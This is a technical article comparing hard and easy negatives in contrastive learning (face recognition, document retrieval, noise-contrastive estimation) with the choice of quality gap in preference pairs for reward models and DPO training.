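# Hard and easy negatives in contrastive learning as a guide to designing preference pairs

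## Contrastive learning, preference pairs and the comparison between them

Contrastive learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a model by comparison. The model receives one example, a second example that matches it and one or more that do not, and training adjusts the model until the match gets the highest score. Engineers use these methods for face recognition, image search and document retrieval. Preference training, the stage at which developers teach a language model which of two answers people like better, also works by comparison. Its training data consists of preference pairs, each containing two responses to the same prompt and a label marking one as better.

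Contrastive learning and preference training both require choosing how bad the losing example should be. Researchers in contrastive learning have studied this choice for years and have found problems at both extremes. A model learns almost nothing from negatives that are too obviously wrong, while the negatives hardest to tell from a match are often mislabeled matches. Someone designing preference pairs can likewise set a good answer against a terrible one or against one nearly as good. How far the findings from contrastive learning apply to that choice depends on what the two kinds of training have in common.

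### Anchors, positives and negatives

Face recognition is the clearest example. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a Google system that turns a photo of a face into 128 numbers, the coordinates of a point. The closer two points are, the more alike the system rates the two faces. Each training example has three photos: an *anchor*, a *positive* showing the same person, and a *negative* showing someone else. Unless the negative is already further from the anchor than the positive by a fixed margin, training moves the positive closer to the anchor and the negative further away. The network learns to ignore lighting and camera angle without being told to, because photos of the same person have to end up close together even when those differ.

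The collection held 100 to 200 million face images of about 8 million people, so a stranger picked at random usually looks nothing like the anchor. Such a photo is an *easy negative*, which the current model already scores far below the positive. A *hard negative* is one that the current model scores close to the positive or above it, perhaps because the person is a lookalike or merely faced the camera from the same side. A photo that confuses the network early in training may be easy later, so Schroff and colleagues chose negatives during training, from batches of around 1,800 images, using the network's latest distances. They avoided searching the whole collection for the hardest negative, explaining that the computation was infeasible and that mislabelled or badly photographed faces would dominate the result. A *false negative* is an example used as a negative that actually matches the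 anchor, such as a photo of the same person labelled with another name.

Contrastive methods differ mainly in their loss, the quantity that training minimises. The *triplet loss*, used in FaceNet, compares one positive with one negative and falls to zero once the positive is closer to the anchor than the negative is by at least the margin. *InfoNCE*, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), places one positive among a set of negatives and penalises the model for assigning the positive too little probability. *Noise-contrastive estimation*, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen proposed in their 2010 paper of the same name, trains a model to distinguish real data from artificial noise.

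Much of contrastive learning needs no human labels. In the usual setup, as *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes it, the positive is a second view of the same data point, such as an altered copy of the same picture, and the negatives are views of other data points. Nobody checks whether any of those show the same thing as the original, so they can include false negatives.

### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

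A preference pair consists of a prompt, a *chosen response*, which the label marks as better, and a *rejected response*, which it marks as worse. The labels come from human raters or, increasingly, from other models. The *quality gap* is the true difference in quality between the two responses, which nobody observes directly. Designers can estimate it from the *score margin*, the difference between the scores that a rater or a model gave the two responses, but this estimate has errors of its own. A pair contains a *label error* when the chosen response is actually worse than the rejected one.

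The standard link between quality and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams from their results. It gives each response a reward r, a single number, and sets the probability that a rater picks A over B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses, A and B, have equal rewards, the probability that A is preferred is 50 per cent. It rises to about 73 per cent if A's reward is higher by 1, and to about 95 per cent if it is higher by 3. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

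In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state the assumptions about raters that this formula requires. Each response has a fixed true value, each rater perceives that value with a personal bias, and the difference between a rater's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one. The spread of that curve is the same for every pair, whether the rater is comparing two poems or two arithmetic answers. This equal spread is hard to believe, so a reward difference of 2 may not mean the same thing for every pair.

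A *reward model* is a neural network that learns from preference pairs to score any response. Its training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Sun and colleagues point out that preference datasets contain very little evidence about any single response. A public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by the same formula used more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, whereas a response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one. The reward model has to infer everything else about that response from the text of other responses, so the choice of which pairs to collect matters a good deal.

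Developers then commonly use the reward model to train the language model by reinforcement learning. They add a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, which they call the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The penalised problem has an exact solution: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for r gives the reward as β times the logarithm of a ratio, the new model's probability for the response over the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so this term cancels in the subtraction. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula yields the loss of direct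 preference optimization, or DPO:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected responses, π is the model being trained, and π_ref is the reference model. Each of the two terms is the *implicit reward* of a response, and their difference is the *implicit margin*.

Training usually starts with π equal to π_ref, so the implicit margin of every pair is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit margin is now 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), about 0.14, and the loss has dropped to about 0.63. This calculation doesn't include the quality gap between the responses, so a brilliant answer paired with gibberish gets the same label as a good answer paired with one almost as good.

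### Building a gap on purpose

A designer who wants to control the quality gap therefore has to do it in the data, by choosing which responses to pair. A *wide-gap pair* has a large quality gap, and a *narrow-gap pair* has a small one.

The most common method draws several responses from one model. A person, a reward model or a language model acting as judge picks the best of N samples as the chosen response. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes two ways to pick the rejected response, either taking the worst of the N or taking one of the others at random. A larger N widens the average gap in rank between chosen and rejected responses. If everything the model might produce is ranked from worst to best, the best of N samples sits, on average, a fraction N/(N+1) of the way up, and the worst a fraction 1/(N+1). With two samples, the average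 distance between them is a third of the range. With sixteen, it is 88 per cent for best against worst, but only 47 per cent for best against random, which can never pass 50 per cent. These distances measure rank, not quality, so a model whose answers are all about equally good will yield pairs with a small quality gap at any N. Pukdee and colleagues add that a larger N leaves fewer comparisons among middling responses.

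Another method takes the two responses from models of different strength. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a model in the same family half its size, and always labeled the larger model's answer as preferred. They needed no judge, whereas in the recipe they were simplifying, grading responses with GPT-4o had cost about $10,000. However, this method controls the quality gap only on average. On some prompts the smaller model gives the better answer, and those pairs are mislabeled.

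The designer can also spoil a good answer by flipping a sign in a derivation, changing a dosage, or deleting the line of code that closes a file. Geng and colleagues suggest such "targeted corruptions" as a way to produce pairs with little effort. This produces a *near-miss pair*, two responses that are almost the same text but differ clearly in quality because one contains a definite fault. Label errors should be rare in such pairs, provided that the original was right and the change really made it worse.

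### Lining up the two vocabularies

The correspondence that researchers usually have in mind looks like this.

| Contrastive learning | Preference training |
|---|---|
| Anchor | Prompt |
| Positive | Chosen response |
| Negative | Rejected response |
| Similarity score | Reward, or implicit reward in DPO |
| False negative | Pair with a label error |

In *SemPA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to sentence triplets that others had already used for contrastive learning. Each triplet has three parts: a sentence, another that follows from it and a third that contradicts it. They put the first sentence into a prompt asking for a paraphrase, then used the second as the chosen response and the third as the rejected one. Contrastive learning on text is usually used to get embeddings, lists of numbers that place sentences of similar meaning close together, and DPO improved those too.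 On seven standard test sets of sentence similarity, the average score of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters rose from 70.0 to 77.7. So the two kinds of loss can have similar effects when applied to the same data. But this data suited the comparison unusually well. A contradiction is not a paraphrase, just as a stranger is not the person in the anchor photo, whereas most rejected responses do answer the prompt, only less well than the chosen ones.

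The correspondence works because the losses reward a difference between scores. The triplet loss falls as the positive's score rises relative to the negative's. InfoNCE compares the positive with many negatives at once, and with a single negative it becomes −log σ(positive's score − negative's score), which is the reward model's loss. With implicit rewards as the scores, it is the DPO loss. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO this way, as the two-response case of a loss built on InfoNCE. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same connection through information theory, and *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reaches it through document search, with the prompt as the query and the response as the document to find.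 Noise-contrastive estimation fits less neatly because the difference it rewards is between the model's and the noise source's log-probabilities for the same example, so it scores each example on its own. This distinction matters for language models because the difference between two responses' scores can grow while both scores fall.

The comparison between false negatives and label errors in the last row of the table is loose. A false negative matches the anchor as well as the positive does, so neither should rank higher, but training pushes the false negative away from the anchor. A label error reverses the true order, so training favours the worse response. The closest equivalent of a false negative is a pair of equally good responses, for which any label is arbitrary.

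### What "hard" means

The comparison is weakest in its use of the word "hard". In contrastive learning, the word mainly means that the current model scores the negative close to the positive or above it, but people who build preference data use it in three senses.

A hard preference pair can be one whose responses are close in quality. *PRMB* (2026), a test of reward models on counselling dialogues, keeps only pairs with moderate quality gaps and discards trivially poor responses to raise the difficulty. A pair can also be hard because its responses are close in wording, as in a near-miss pair, or because the model's implicit margin between them is near zero. The last meaning is closest to the contrastive sense, but every implicit margin is zero at the start of DPO, so the measure cannot yet distinguish one pair from another.

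Authors easily slip between these senses. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which concerns training on mathematics, calls pairs easy when the two responses are far apart in meaning, and contrasts them with "hard negatives" that lie near the model's decision boundary. Distance in meaning and distance from the decision boundary may often go together, but they don't have to. A correct solution and a copy with one wrong digit are close in wording but far apart in quality. Two good essays on the same question may share hardly a sentence and have no difference in quality that a rater could name, but a model that has learned to favour length may still score one well above the other. A fluent falsehood is much worse than a clumsy true answer, yet the model may score the falsehood higher.

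In face recognition, making a negative harder for the model doesn't change whether its label is correct, because a stranger who closely resembles the anchor is still a different person. In preference pairs, the effect on the label depends on what "hard" means. If it means close in quality, harder pairs have less reliable labels, since under the Bradley–Terry formula the rater's choice approaches a coin toss as the quality gap shrinks. If it means close in wording, or difficult for the model to rank, the label can stay as reliable as before. Advice to use harder negatives may therefore lead one designer to pair two nearly equal answers and another to pair a good answer with a copy that contains a single fatal mistake.

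## Why easy negatives stop teaching

At each training step, the program calculates how a slight change in each of the neural network's parameters would affect the loss, then shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers it. A negative's contribution to the step is how strongly the loss responds to the negative's score, multiplied by how strongly that score responds to the parameters. The first factor is the negative's *gradient weight*. It depends only on the loss formula and the current scores, and for an easy negative it is usually zero or very nearly zero.

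### The weight in the triplet loss and in InfoNCE

The triplet loss for an anchor a, a positive p and a negative n is

loss = max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + margin),

where d is the distance between two points. Take a positive at distance 0.3 and a margin of 0.2. A negative at 0.6 gives 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.1, which the maximum replaces with a loss of 0. A negative at 0.4 gives a loss of 0.1. One at 0.2, closer to the anchor than the positive is, gives 0.3.

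The cut-off in this example is at a distance of 0.5. Beyond it, the weight is 0. Moving the negative at 0.6 slightly nearer or further leaves the loss at 0, so the triplet does not change the network or pull the positive towards the anchor. Inside the cut-off, the other two negatives both have a weight of 1, although one has three times the loss of the other.

In InfoNCE the weight shrinks gradually. With s for similarity to the anchor, the loss is

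loss = −log [ e^(s_p/τ) / (e^(s_p/τ) + Σ e^(s_n/τ)) ].

The sum runs over all the negatives, and τ is the *temperature*, a positive number that the designer sets. The fraction is a softmax, a formula that turns a set of scores into shares adding up to one. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, show that a negative's weight is its share divided by τ. Suppose the positive has similarity 0.8, two negatives have 0.7 and 0.0, and the temperature is 0.1. The three exponentials are e^8 ≈ 2,981, e^7 ≈ 1,097 and e^0 = 1, which add up to 4,079. The hard negative's share is about 0.27 and the easy one's about 0.0002. Dividing by τ multiplies both by ten, so the hard negative has about 1,100 times the weight of the easy one.

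The positive's weight is as large as all the negatives' weights combined, so it also depends on how hard they are. Here it is 0.27, again before dividing by τ. Without the hard negative it would be 0.0003, about 800 times smaller, and the positive would hardly move closer to the anchor. When an anchor has thousands of negatives, a few hard ones can keep the positive's weight from becoming this small, and the easy ones do little harm beyond taking up computing time. A preference pair has only one rejected response, so if the model already scores it far below the chosen one, nothing else in the pair can keep the weight from becoming small.

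### What the temperature does

The temperature determines how steeply the weight falls off as negatives get easier. This is the same example at four temperatures:

| Temperature | Share of negative at 0.7 | Share of negative at 0.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.0000001 | 1,200,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.0002 | 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 2 |

As τ approaches zero, only the hardest negative affects the loss, and Wang and Liu show that InfoNCE then behaves like a triplet loss with a margin of zero. As τ grows without limit, all negatives get the same weight.

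Wang and Liu trained image networks without labels at a range of temperatures. They tested each network by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its output. On ImageNet100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, the classifier's accuracy was 71.5 per cent at a temperature of 0.07, 75.1 at 0.3 and 63.6 at 1. With a loss that gave every negative the same weight, accuracy was 48.1. When they kept the equal weights but used only the 4,095 negatives nearest to each anchor, it rose to 74.3. Three other image collections showed the same pattern. The steep weighting in InfoNCE is therefore one way of concentrating on hard negatives, and selecting them beforehand works about as well. This matters for preference data because the designer often controls the pairs but not the loss.

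Wang and Liu attribute the drop at 0.07 to false negatives among the nearest images. The best temperature is thus a compromise, and *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) proposes adapting it during training instead of fixing it.

Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, control hardness separately from temperature. They multiply a negative's chance of selection by e^(β × similarity), so a larger β favours harder negatives, and they add a statistical correction for false negatives. Dong, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Hard Negative Samples for Contrastive Learning*, compared the correction alone (β = 0) with the full method on a small image network. Favouring hard negatives raised accuracy from 84.6 to 85.9 per cent on a dataset with 10 categories, from 53.8 to 58.7 on one with 100, and from 25.6 to 37.2 on one with 200. Random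 negatives may be less useful when there are many categories, since few of them will come from a category that resembles the anchor's. But all these runs used a temperature of 0.5, at which InfoNCE favours hard negatives only mildly, so a lower temperature might have produced some of the same gain.

### Training without the easy negatives

Even a tiny weight could matter if there are enough easy negatives. Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* They used MoCo v2, a system that compares each photograph with a long queue of stored ones, and trained it without labels on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. At every training step, they ranked the negatives by their current similarity to the anchor and removed those in a chosen range of the ranking. They then measured accuracy with a linear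 classifier, averaging over three runs.

| Negatives used in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 67.5 |
| Hardest 5% only | 66.7 |
| Next hardest 5% only | 51.9 |
| The 5% after that only | 19.5 |
| All except the hardest 5% | 62.0 |
| All except the hardest 10% | 57.0 |
| All except the hardest 15% | 47.9 |

When Cai and colleagues trained with only the hardest 5 per cent of negatives, accuracy came within a percentage point of training with all of them. Training with the other 95 per cent gave 62 per cent accuracy, more than five points short of the full set. Even that figure overstates what a typical easy negative contributes. Softmax weights are relative, so once the hardest 5 per cent are gone, the hardest of the remainder take over most of the weight. Accuracy dropped further each time the next-hardest slice was removed.

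Training on the second band alone gave 51.9 per cent accuracy, yet removing only that band left accuracy at 67.5 per cent. The network learned a good deal from these negatives when it had no harder ones, but they added nothing when it did. By analogy, wide-gap preference pairs could be useful in a dataset that has no others and unnecessary in one that has plenty of narrow-gap pairs.

The hardest 0.1 per cent of negatives were an exception, because removing them raised accuracy from 64.8 to 66.3 per cent at a temperature of 0.07. The whole gain came from removing false negatives, which here were photographs from the anchor's own category. At the usual temperature of 0.2, the gain was only 0.2 points. Cai and colleagues studied one system on one dataset, so the 5 per cent figure may not hold elsewhere.

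Hard negatives are much rarer in document search. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, trained a network that turns queries and documents into points and returns the documents nearest to the query. Almost every document in a large collection is obviously irrelevant to a given query. If 100 documents out of a million are hard to tell from the right answer, only about one in 1,250 random batches of eight will contain any of them.

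Xiong and colleagues therefore had the network search the whole collection during training and drew each negative at random from the top 200 results, excluding relevant documents. They call this method ANCE. Because the network keeps changing, they periodically recomputed every document's position, which took about ten hours each time. They compared ANCE with three other sources of negatives and checked how many negatives from each were among the 100 irrelevant documents the network scored highest.

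| Source of negatives | Among the 100 highest-scored | Search quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 0% | 0.280 |
| Hardest documents in the batch | 0% | 0.279 |
| Top results of a keyword search | 15% | 0.299 |
| Top results of the network itself (ANCE) | 63%, rising to 100% | 0.330 |

Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten, and search quality is the average of these scores. For a fair comparison, the table includes only networks first trained on keyword-search negatives. Picking the hardest document in the batch was no better than picking at random, because the batch contained no hard ones.

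Xiong and colleagues also measured the size of the gradient directly. With random negatives, the loss and gradient were both close to zero, while ANCE negatives produced gradients orders of magnitude larger. They argue from sampling theory that the ideal method would draw each negative in proportion to the size of the gradient it produces, because the training steps then vary least. The argument assumes correct labels, though, and a false negative can also produce a very large gradient.

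The keyword-search negatives were too easy in another way. They were hard by one standard, because they shared words with the query, but most were not the documents that the network itself confused with the right answer. On a test with full documents, networks trained on them did well at reordering the results of a keyword search, scoring 0.626 on a scale from 0 to 1. When searching the whole collection, they scored 0.529, barely better than the keyword search itself at 0.519. ANCE scored 0.641 on the first task and 0.615 on the second.

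### Noise that is too easy to recognise

Noise-contrastive estimation lets the designer invent the negatives outright, as noise with a known distribution. The aim is to learn the distribution of the real data. For an example u, the classifier that separates the two estimates the probability that u is real as

h(u) = p_m(u) / (p_m(u) + ν p_n(u)),

where p_m is the probability density under the model, p_n is the density under the noise distribution, and ν is the number of noise examples per real one. Differentiating the loss with respect to log p_m(u) shows that a noise example has weight h(u) and a real one has weight 1 − h(u). Each example counts in proportion to the classifier's error on it. With ν = 1, a noise example that is 999 times as probable under the noise distribution as under the model has a weight of 0.001.

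Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, proved that the method finds the right distribution given enough data. The proof assumes very little about the noise, mainly that it has nonzero probability wherever the data do. They still advised choosing noise that resembles the data in some respect, such as the correlations between variables. They reasoned that if the noise is too different, the classifier can succeed without learning much about the structure of the data.

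Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) found in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* that density-ratio estimates become unreliable once the Kullback–Leibler divergence between data and noise exceeds about 20 nats. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the data density to the noise density, averaged over the data, so at 20 nats a typical real example is e^20, or nearly 500 million, times as probable under the data distribution as under the noise. A classifier can then be almost perfectly accurate while its estimate of the ratio is badly wrong, a failure that Rhodes and colleagues call the density chasm.

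In the simplest demonstration, one bell curve was a million times narrower than the other, and there was only one number to estimate. Even with 10,000 examples from each curve, the value that minimised the loss was far from the true one. The search for the minimum couldn't be at fault, because it was possible to try every plausible value. Exponentially more examples reduced the error only linearly.

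Their remedy is to replace the one easy comparison with several harder ones. They create a chain of intermediate datasets that change gradually from data to noise, train classifiers to separate each dataset from its neighbour, and multiply the resulting ratios. In the bell-curve problem, this was more accurate with 100 examples than the single comparison was with 100,000. They also tested it on images of handwritten digits, measuring the results in bits per dimension, where lower is better. A Gaussian fitted to the digits scores 2.01. A single comparison with noise from that Gaussian improved the score to 1.96 at best, so the model had learned almost nothing about digits. The chain brought it down to between 1.35 and 1.39. When the noise came from a neural network that already produced digit-like images, the single comparison worked nearly as well as the chain. A preference dataset could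 imitate the chain by including comparisons between middling responses instead of only pairing the best sample with the worst.

Rhodes and colleagues blame the limited number of examples. *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) proves that there would be a problem even with unlimited data. It considers two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are a distance R apart, with the noise centred at zero and the data's centre to be learned. If the model starts equal to the noise, the initial loss is log 2, about 0.69. The lowest possible loss is roughly e^(−R²/8), which is a few millionths when R is 10. The loss is almost flat around the right answer, because any model that puts the data's centre in roughly the right place already separates the two groups nearly perfectly. The number of steps ordinary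 gradient descent needs therefore grows exponentially with the distance.

The proof assumes conventional step sizes. Liu and colleagues show that rescaling every gradient to the same length makes the number of steps manageable in this example, so a small gradient can still point in a useful direction. But rescaling lengthens the whole step without changing each example's share of it, so an easy example in a batch with hard ones still contributes almost nothing.

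### Why a copy of the data is not the best noise

The hardest possible noise has exactly the same distribution as the data. It is a reasonable choice, though not necessarily the best one. Gutmann and Hyvärinen calculated its expected squared error for large samples and a model whose probabilities already add up to one. With equal numbers of real and noise examples, the error is twice the theoretical minimum. With ten noise examples per real one, it is 1.1 times the minimum.

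Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, looked for the noise that gives the smallest error for a fixed total number of examples. Suppose the task is to estimate the variance of a bell curve centred at zero, the noise is also a bell curve centred at zero, and there are as many noise examples as real ones. The best noise then has 3.84 times the variance of the data. This noise is harder than most. Its divergence from the data is about 0.3 nats, far below the 20 at which Rhodes and colleagues ran into trouble, though one-dimensional curves are much simpler than images.

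The best noise of any shape is stranger. For two limiting cases, noise almost identical to the data and noise examples that vastly outnumber the real ones, Chehab and colleagues derived the formula

best p_n(x) ∝ p_d(x) · ‖g(x)‖,

where p_d is the data's density and g(x) measures how much the log-probability of x changes when the parameter changes. The norm ‖·‖ includes a rescaling that makes no difference when there is only one parameter. Good noise examples are therefore ones that could pass for data and whose probability depends strongly on the thing to be learned. For the variance of a bell curve, the formula puts no noise at all at exactly one standard deviation from the centre. Widening the curve slightly lowers its middle and raises its tails, but leaves its height at that point unchanged, so an example there provides no information about the variance, however realistic it is.

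In the numerical tests of Chehab and colleagues, noise built with this formula also worked better than a copy of the data well outside the two limiting cases. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) also finds the formula useful at any proportion of noise. However, the tests involve simple curves with a single unknown, and calculating g requires the distribution that the model is supposed to learn, so nobody can apply the formula directly to a large model. It is only an analogy for preference pairs, but a useful one, because it favours a rejected response that could pass for a good answer but gets wrong something the model still has to learn. Two responses of almost equal quality may differ only in ways unrelated to what the model still has to learn.

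## Why the hardest negatives mislead

The hardest negatives produce the largest gradients, but they are not necessarily the best ones to train on. A negative can score high because the model has mistaken a non-match for a match, an error that training should correct, or because it really is a match that nobody labelled as one. In the second case, the large gradient pushes the model away from a right answer.

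False negatives, which are candidates that truly match the anchor, can be common among the hardest negatives. As an invented example, suppose an anchor has 1,000 candidate negatives, and 10 of them truly match it. A negative drawn at random is false 1 per cent of the time. A trained model will score most of the matches highly, so suppose that 8 of the 10 are among the 20 candidates it rates most similar to the anchor. A negative drawn from those 20 is false 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.2 per cent for one drawn from the other 980.

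The problem gets worse as the model improves. If further training brought the last two matches into the top 20, half of the negatives drawn from there would be false, whereas only 1 per cent would still be false if the model ranked the candidates at random. InfoNCE also gives the most similar negatives the most weight, so a few false negatives can dominate the update even in a large batch of easy ones.

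### False negatives in document search

Real rates can be even higher than in the example. MS MARCO, a standard training collection built from Bing searches, contains 8.8 million passages, but on average only 1.1 are marked as relevant to each question. The annotators looked at a few passages per question, and everything they didn't mark counts as a negative. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) read the unmarked passages that a search network ranked highest for 100 questions and found that about 70 per cent were relevant. For example, one question asks for the name of the test for a ruptured Achilles tendon, and both the marked passage and the unmarked passage that the network ranked first name the Thompson test.

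They then trained search networks on this collection and scored them in the same way as in the ANCE comparison. With random negatives, the score was 0.333. With unfiltered hard negatives from the top of the ranking, it fell to 0.260. When they took negatives from the same ranking but first removed those that were probably false, it rose to 0.364. So the hard negatives were useful once the labels were mostly right. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of better labels, because the filter also discarded passages it classified with low confidence, so the remaining negatives were probably easier as well as more reliable.

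Unfiltered hard negatives do not always do this much harm. ANCE improved search without such a filter. *Condenser* (2021), which describes a different pre-training method, also reports a gain from unfiltered negatives and suggests that a better search network finds better negatives. Sampling depth may matter too. ANCE draws negatives at random from the top 200 results, so it will often miss the few highest-ranked results, where false negatives are most concentrated.

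The rate also varies widely between collections. Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues (2024), in *NV-Retriever*, had a language model judge the negatives that a search network ranked highest. It judged 38.8 per cent of them relevant in Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, and 47 per cent in a set from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used GPT-4o to look for false negatives in training examples. By their counts, it found at least one in 67 per cent of the MS MARCO examples (their text gives 56) but in under 3 per cent of the examples from a collection of scientific papers. Most examples had about 20 negatives or more, so a much smaller share of the individual negatives were false.

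### Collapse and noisy gradients

The hardest negatives can ruin training even if every label is right. Schroff and colleagues found that selecting them early in training could cause *collapse*, in which the network assigns every face to the same point. When all points coincide, every distance is zero, so the loss of each triplet equals the margin, which was 0.2 in FaceNet. A triplet whose negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is has a loss above the margin. If training uses only such triplets, collapse lowers the loss.

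To prevent this, they used *semi-hard* negatives, which are further from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin. With a positive at distance 0.3 and a margin of 0.2, semi-hard negatives lie between 0.3 and 0.5. These triplets have losses between 0 and 0.2, so a collapse would raise the loss instead of lowering it.

Wu, Manmatha and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning*, identified two further problems with very close negatives. One arises because FaceNet squares its distances. The gradient of a squared distance is proportional to the distance, so a distant positive moves strongly towards the anchor while a nearby negative hardly moves away. If the positive is 0.5 from the anchor and the negative is 0.05 from it, the pull is ten times as strong as the push, and over many triplets the points drift together.

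Using plain distances makes all the pushes equally strong but doesn't solve the other problem, their direction. A push moves the negative away from the anchor along the line between the two points. If the points are 0.01 apart and random variation in training shifts each of them by about 0.05, that line could run in almost any direction, so the gradient is mostly noise.

Wu and colleagues proposed choosing negatives evenly across the range of distances, with a cap on how often the rarest distances come up. They reasoned that random sampling gives almost nothing but easy negatives, because in a space of 128 dimensions nearly all random points are about equally far from the anchor. Semi-hard negatives come from a narrow band of distances, which empties as the network improves. They tested whether the network could find another photograph of the same product, using products not seen in training.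 With their own loss, the nearest photograph was correct 37.5 per cent of the time after training on random negatives, 61.0 per cent with semi-hard ones and 61.7 per cent with evenly spread ones. With a triplet loss on plain distances, evenly spread negatives beat semi-hard ones by more, 54.5 to 47.4 per cent. In these results, avoiding easy negatives mattered more than the exact rule for choosing among the harder ones.

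Training on the hardest negatives doesn't always cause collapse. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) points out that earlier results conflict. FaceNet collapsed with batches of more than a thousand images, while other researchers used the hardest negatives successfully and got worse results from easier negatives. The hardest negative in a large batch is usually harder than the hardest in a small one, which could explain part of the disagreement.

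### Making the hardest negatives usable

Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, argue that avoiding the hardest negatives is a mistake, since correctly labelled ones are the cases the network gets wrong. They blame the loss for the failures and give two reasons. First, the network rescales every point to lie on a sphere of radius 1. If a negative almost coincides with the anchor, the gradient mainly shortens the negative's vector, and rescaling restores its length, so the negative hardly moves. Second, changing the parameters to move the anchor towards the positive also moves anything that resembles the anchor, including the negative. They call this effect *entanglement*.

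Their solution is to drop the positive from the loss whenever the negative is more similar to the anchor than the positive is. With s_p and s_n for the two similarities, the loss becomes

loss = λ s_n if s_n > s_p, and the usual triplet loss otherwise.

With λ set to 1, training only has to separate the negative from the anchor, without also moving the anchor towards the positive. The table shows how often the nearest image in the collection belonged to the right class.

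| Images | Semi-hard negatives, usual loss (%) | Hardest negatives, changed loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel rooms | 18.8 | 29.2 |
| Cars | 67.9 | 73.4 |
| Birds | 56.7 | 57.7 |
| Online products | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| Clothes | 90.6 | 90.9 |

The gain was largest for hotel rooms, where the negative was still closer than the positive in many triplets late in training. Some of the improvement may instead come from the wider spread within each class that results from dropping the positive. Xuan and colleagues believe this spread helps the network with classes it has never seen. The new loss still pushes false negatives away as strongly as true ones.

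### Correcting the loss for false negatives

When there are no labels, nobody can tell which negatives are false, but it may still be possible to estimate their combined effect. Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, start from the fact that randomly drawn examples are a mixture. A fraction q of them, the *class prior*, belongs to the anchor's category, and the rest does not. InfoNCE uses the sum of e^(s/τ) over the negatives. The average of that quantity over random examples is

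average over all = q × (average over matches) + (1 − q) × (average over non-matches).

The loss ought to use only the non-matches, so they solve for that term:

average over non-matches = [average over all − q × (average over matches)] / (1 − q).

Altered copies of the anchor stand in for the matches. Suppose there are ten equally common categories, so q is 0.1, and the average is 3 over all examples and 12 over matches. The corrected average is (3 − 0.1 × 12) / 0.9 = 2, while the ordinary loss would use 3, which is 50% too high. With few examples the estimate can be negative, so the method never lets it fall below e^(−1/τ), the lowest possible value.

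Adding this correction to SimCLR, a standard method that uses the other images in a batch as negatives, raised accuracy by 4.26 percentage points on STL10, a collection of photographs in ten categories. On photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, the gain over a different standard method was smaller, from 73.58 to 74.6 per cent. The smaller gain fits the theory, since a random negative comes from the anchor's own category about 10 per cent of the time with ten categories and 1 per cent with 100. The change of method could also have affected the result.

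The correction has two weaknesses. It adjusts the total without identifying any false negative, so training still pushes each one somewhat away from the anchor. It also relies on altered copies, and two crops of one photograph of a dog are usually more alike than photographs of two different dogs.

Robinson and colleagues combined the correction with a preference for hard negatives, and used the parameter β to set the strength of that preference. On STL10, the combination was 7.3 points more accurate than SimCLR and 3.2 points more accurate than the correction alone. Hard sampling and the correction each improved on SimCLR by a similar amount when used alone, and using both worked best.

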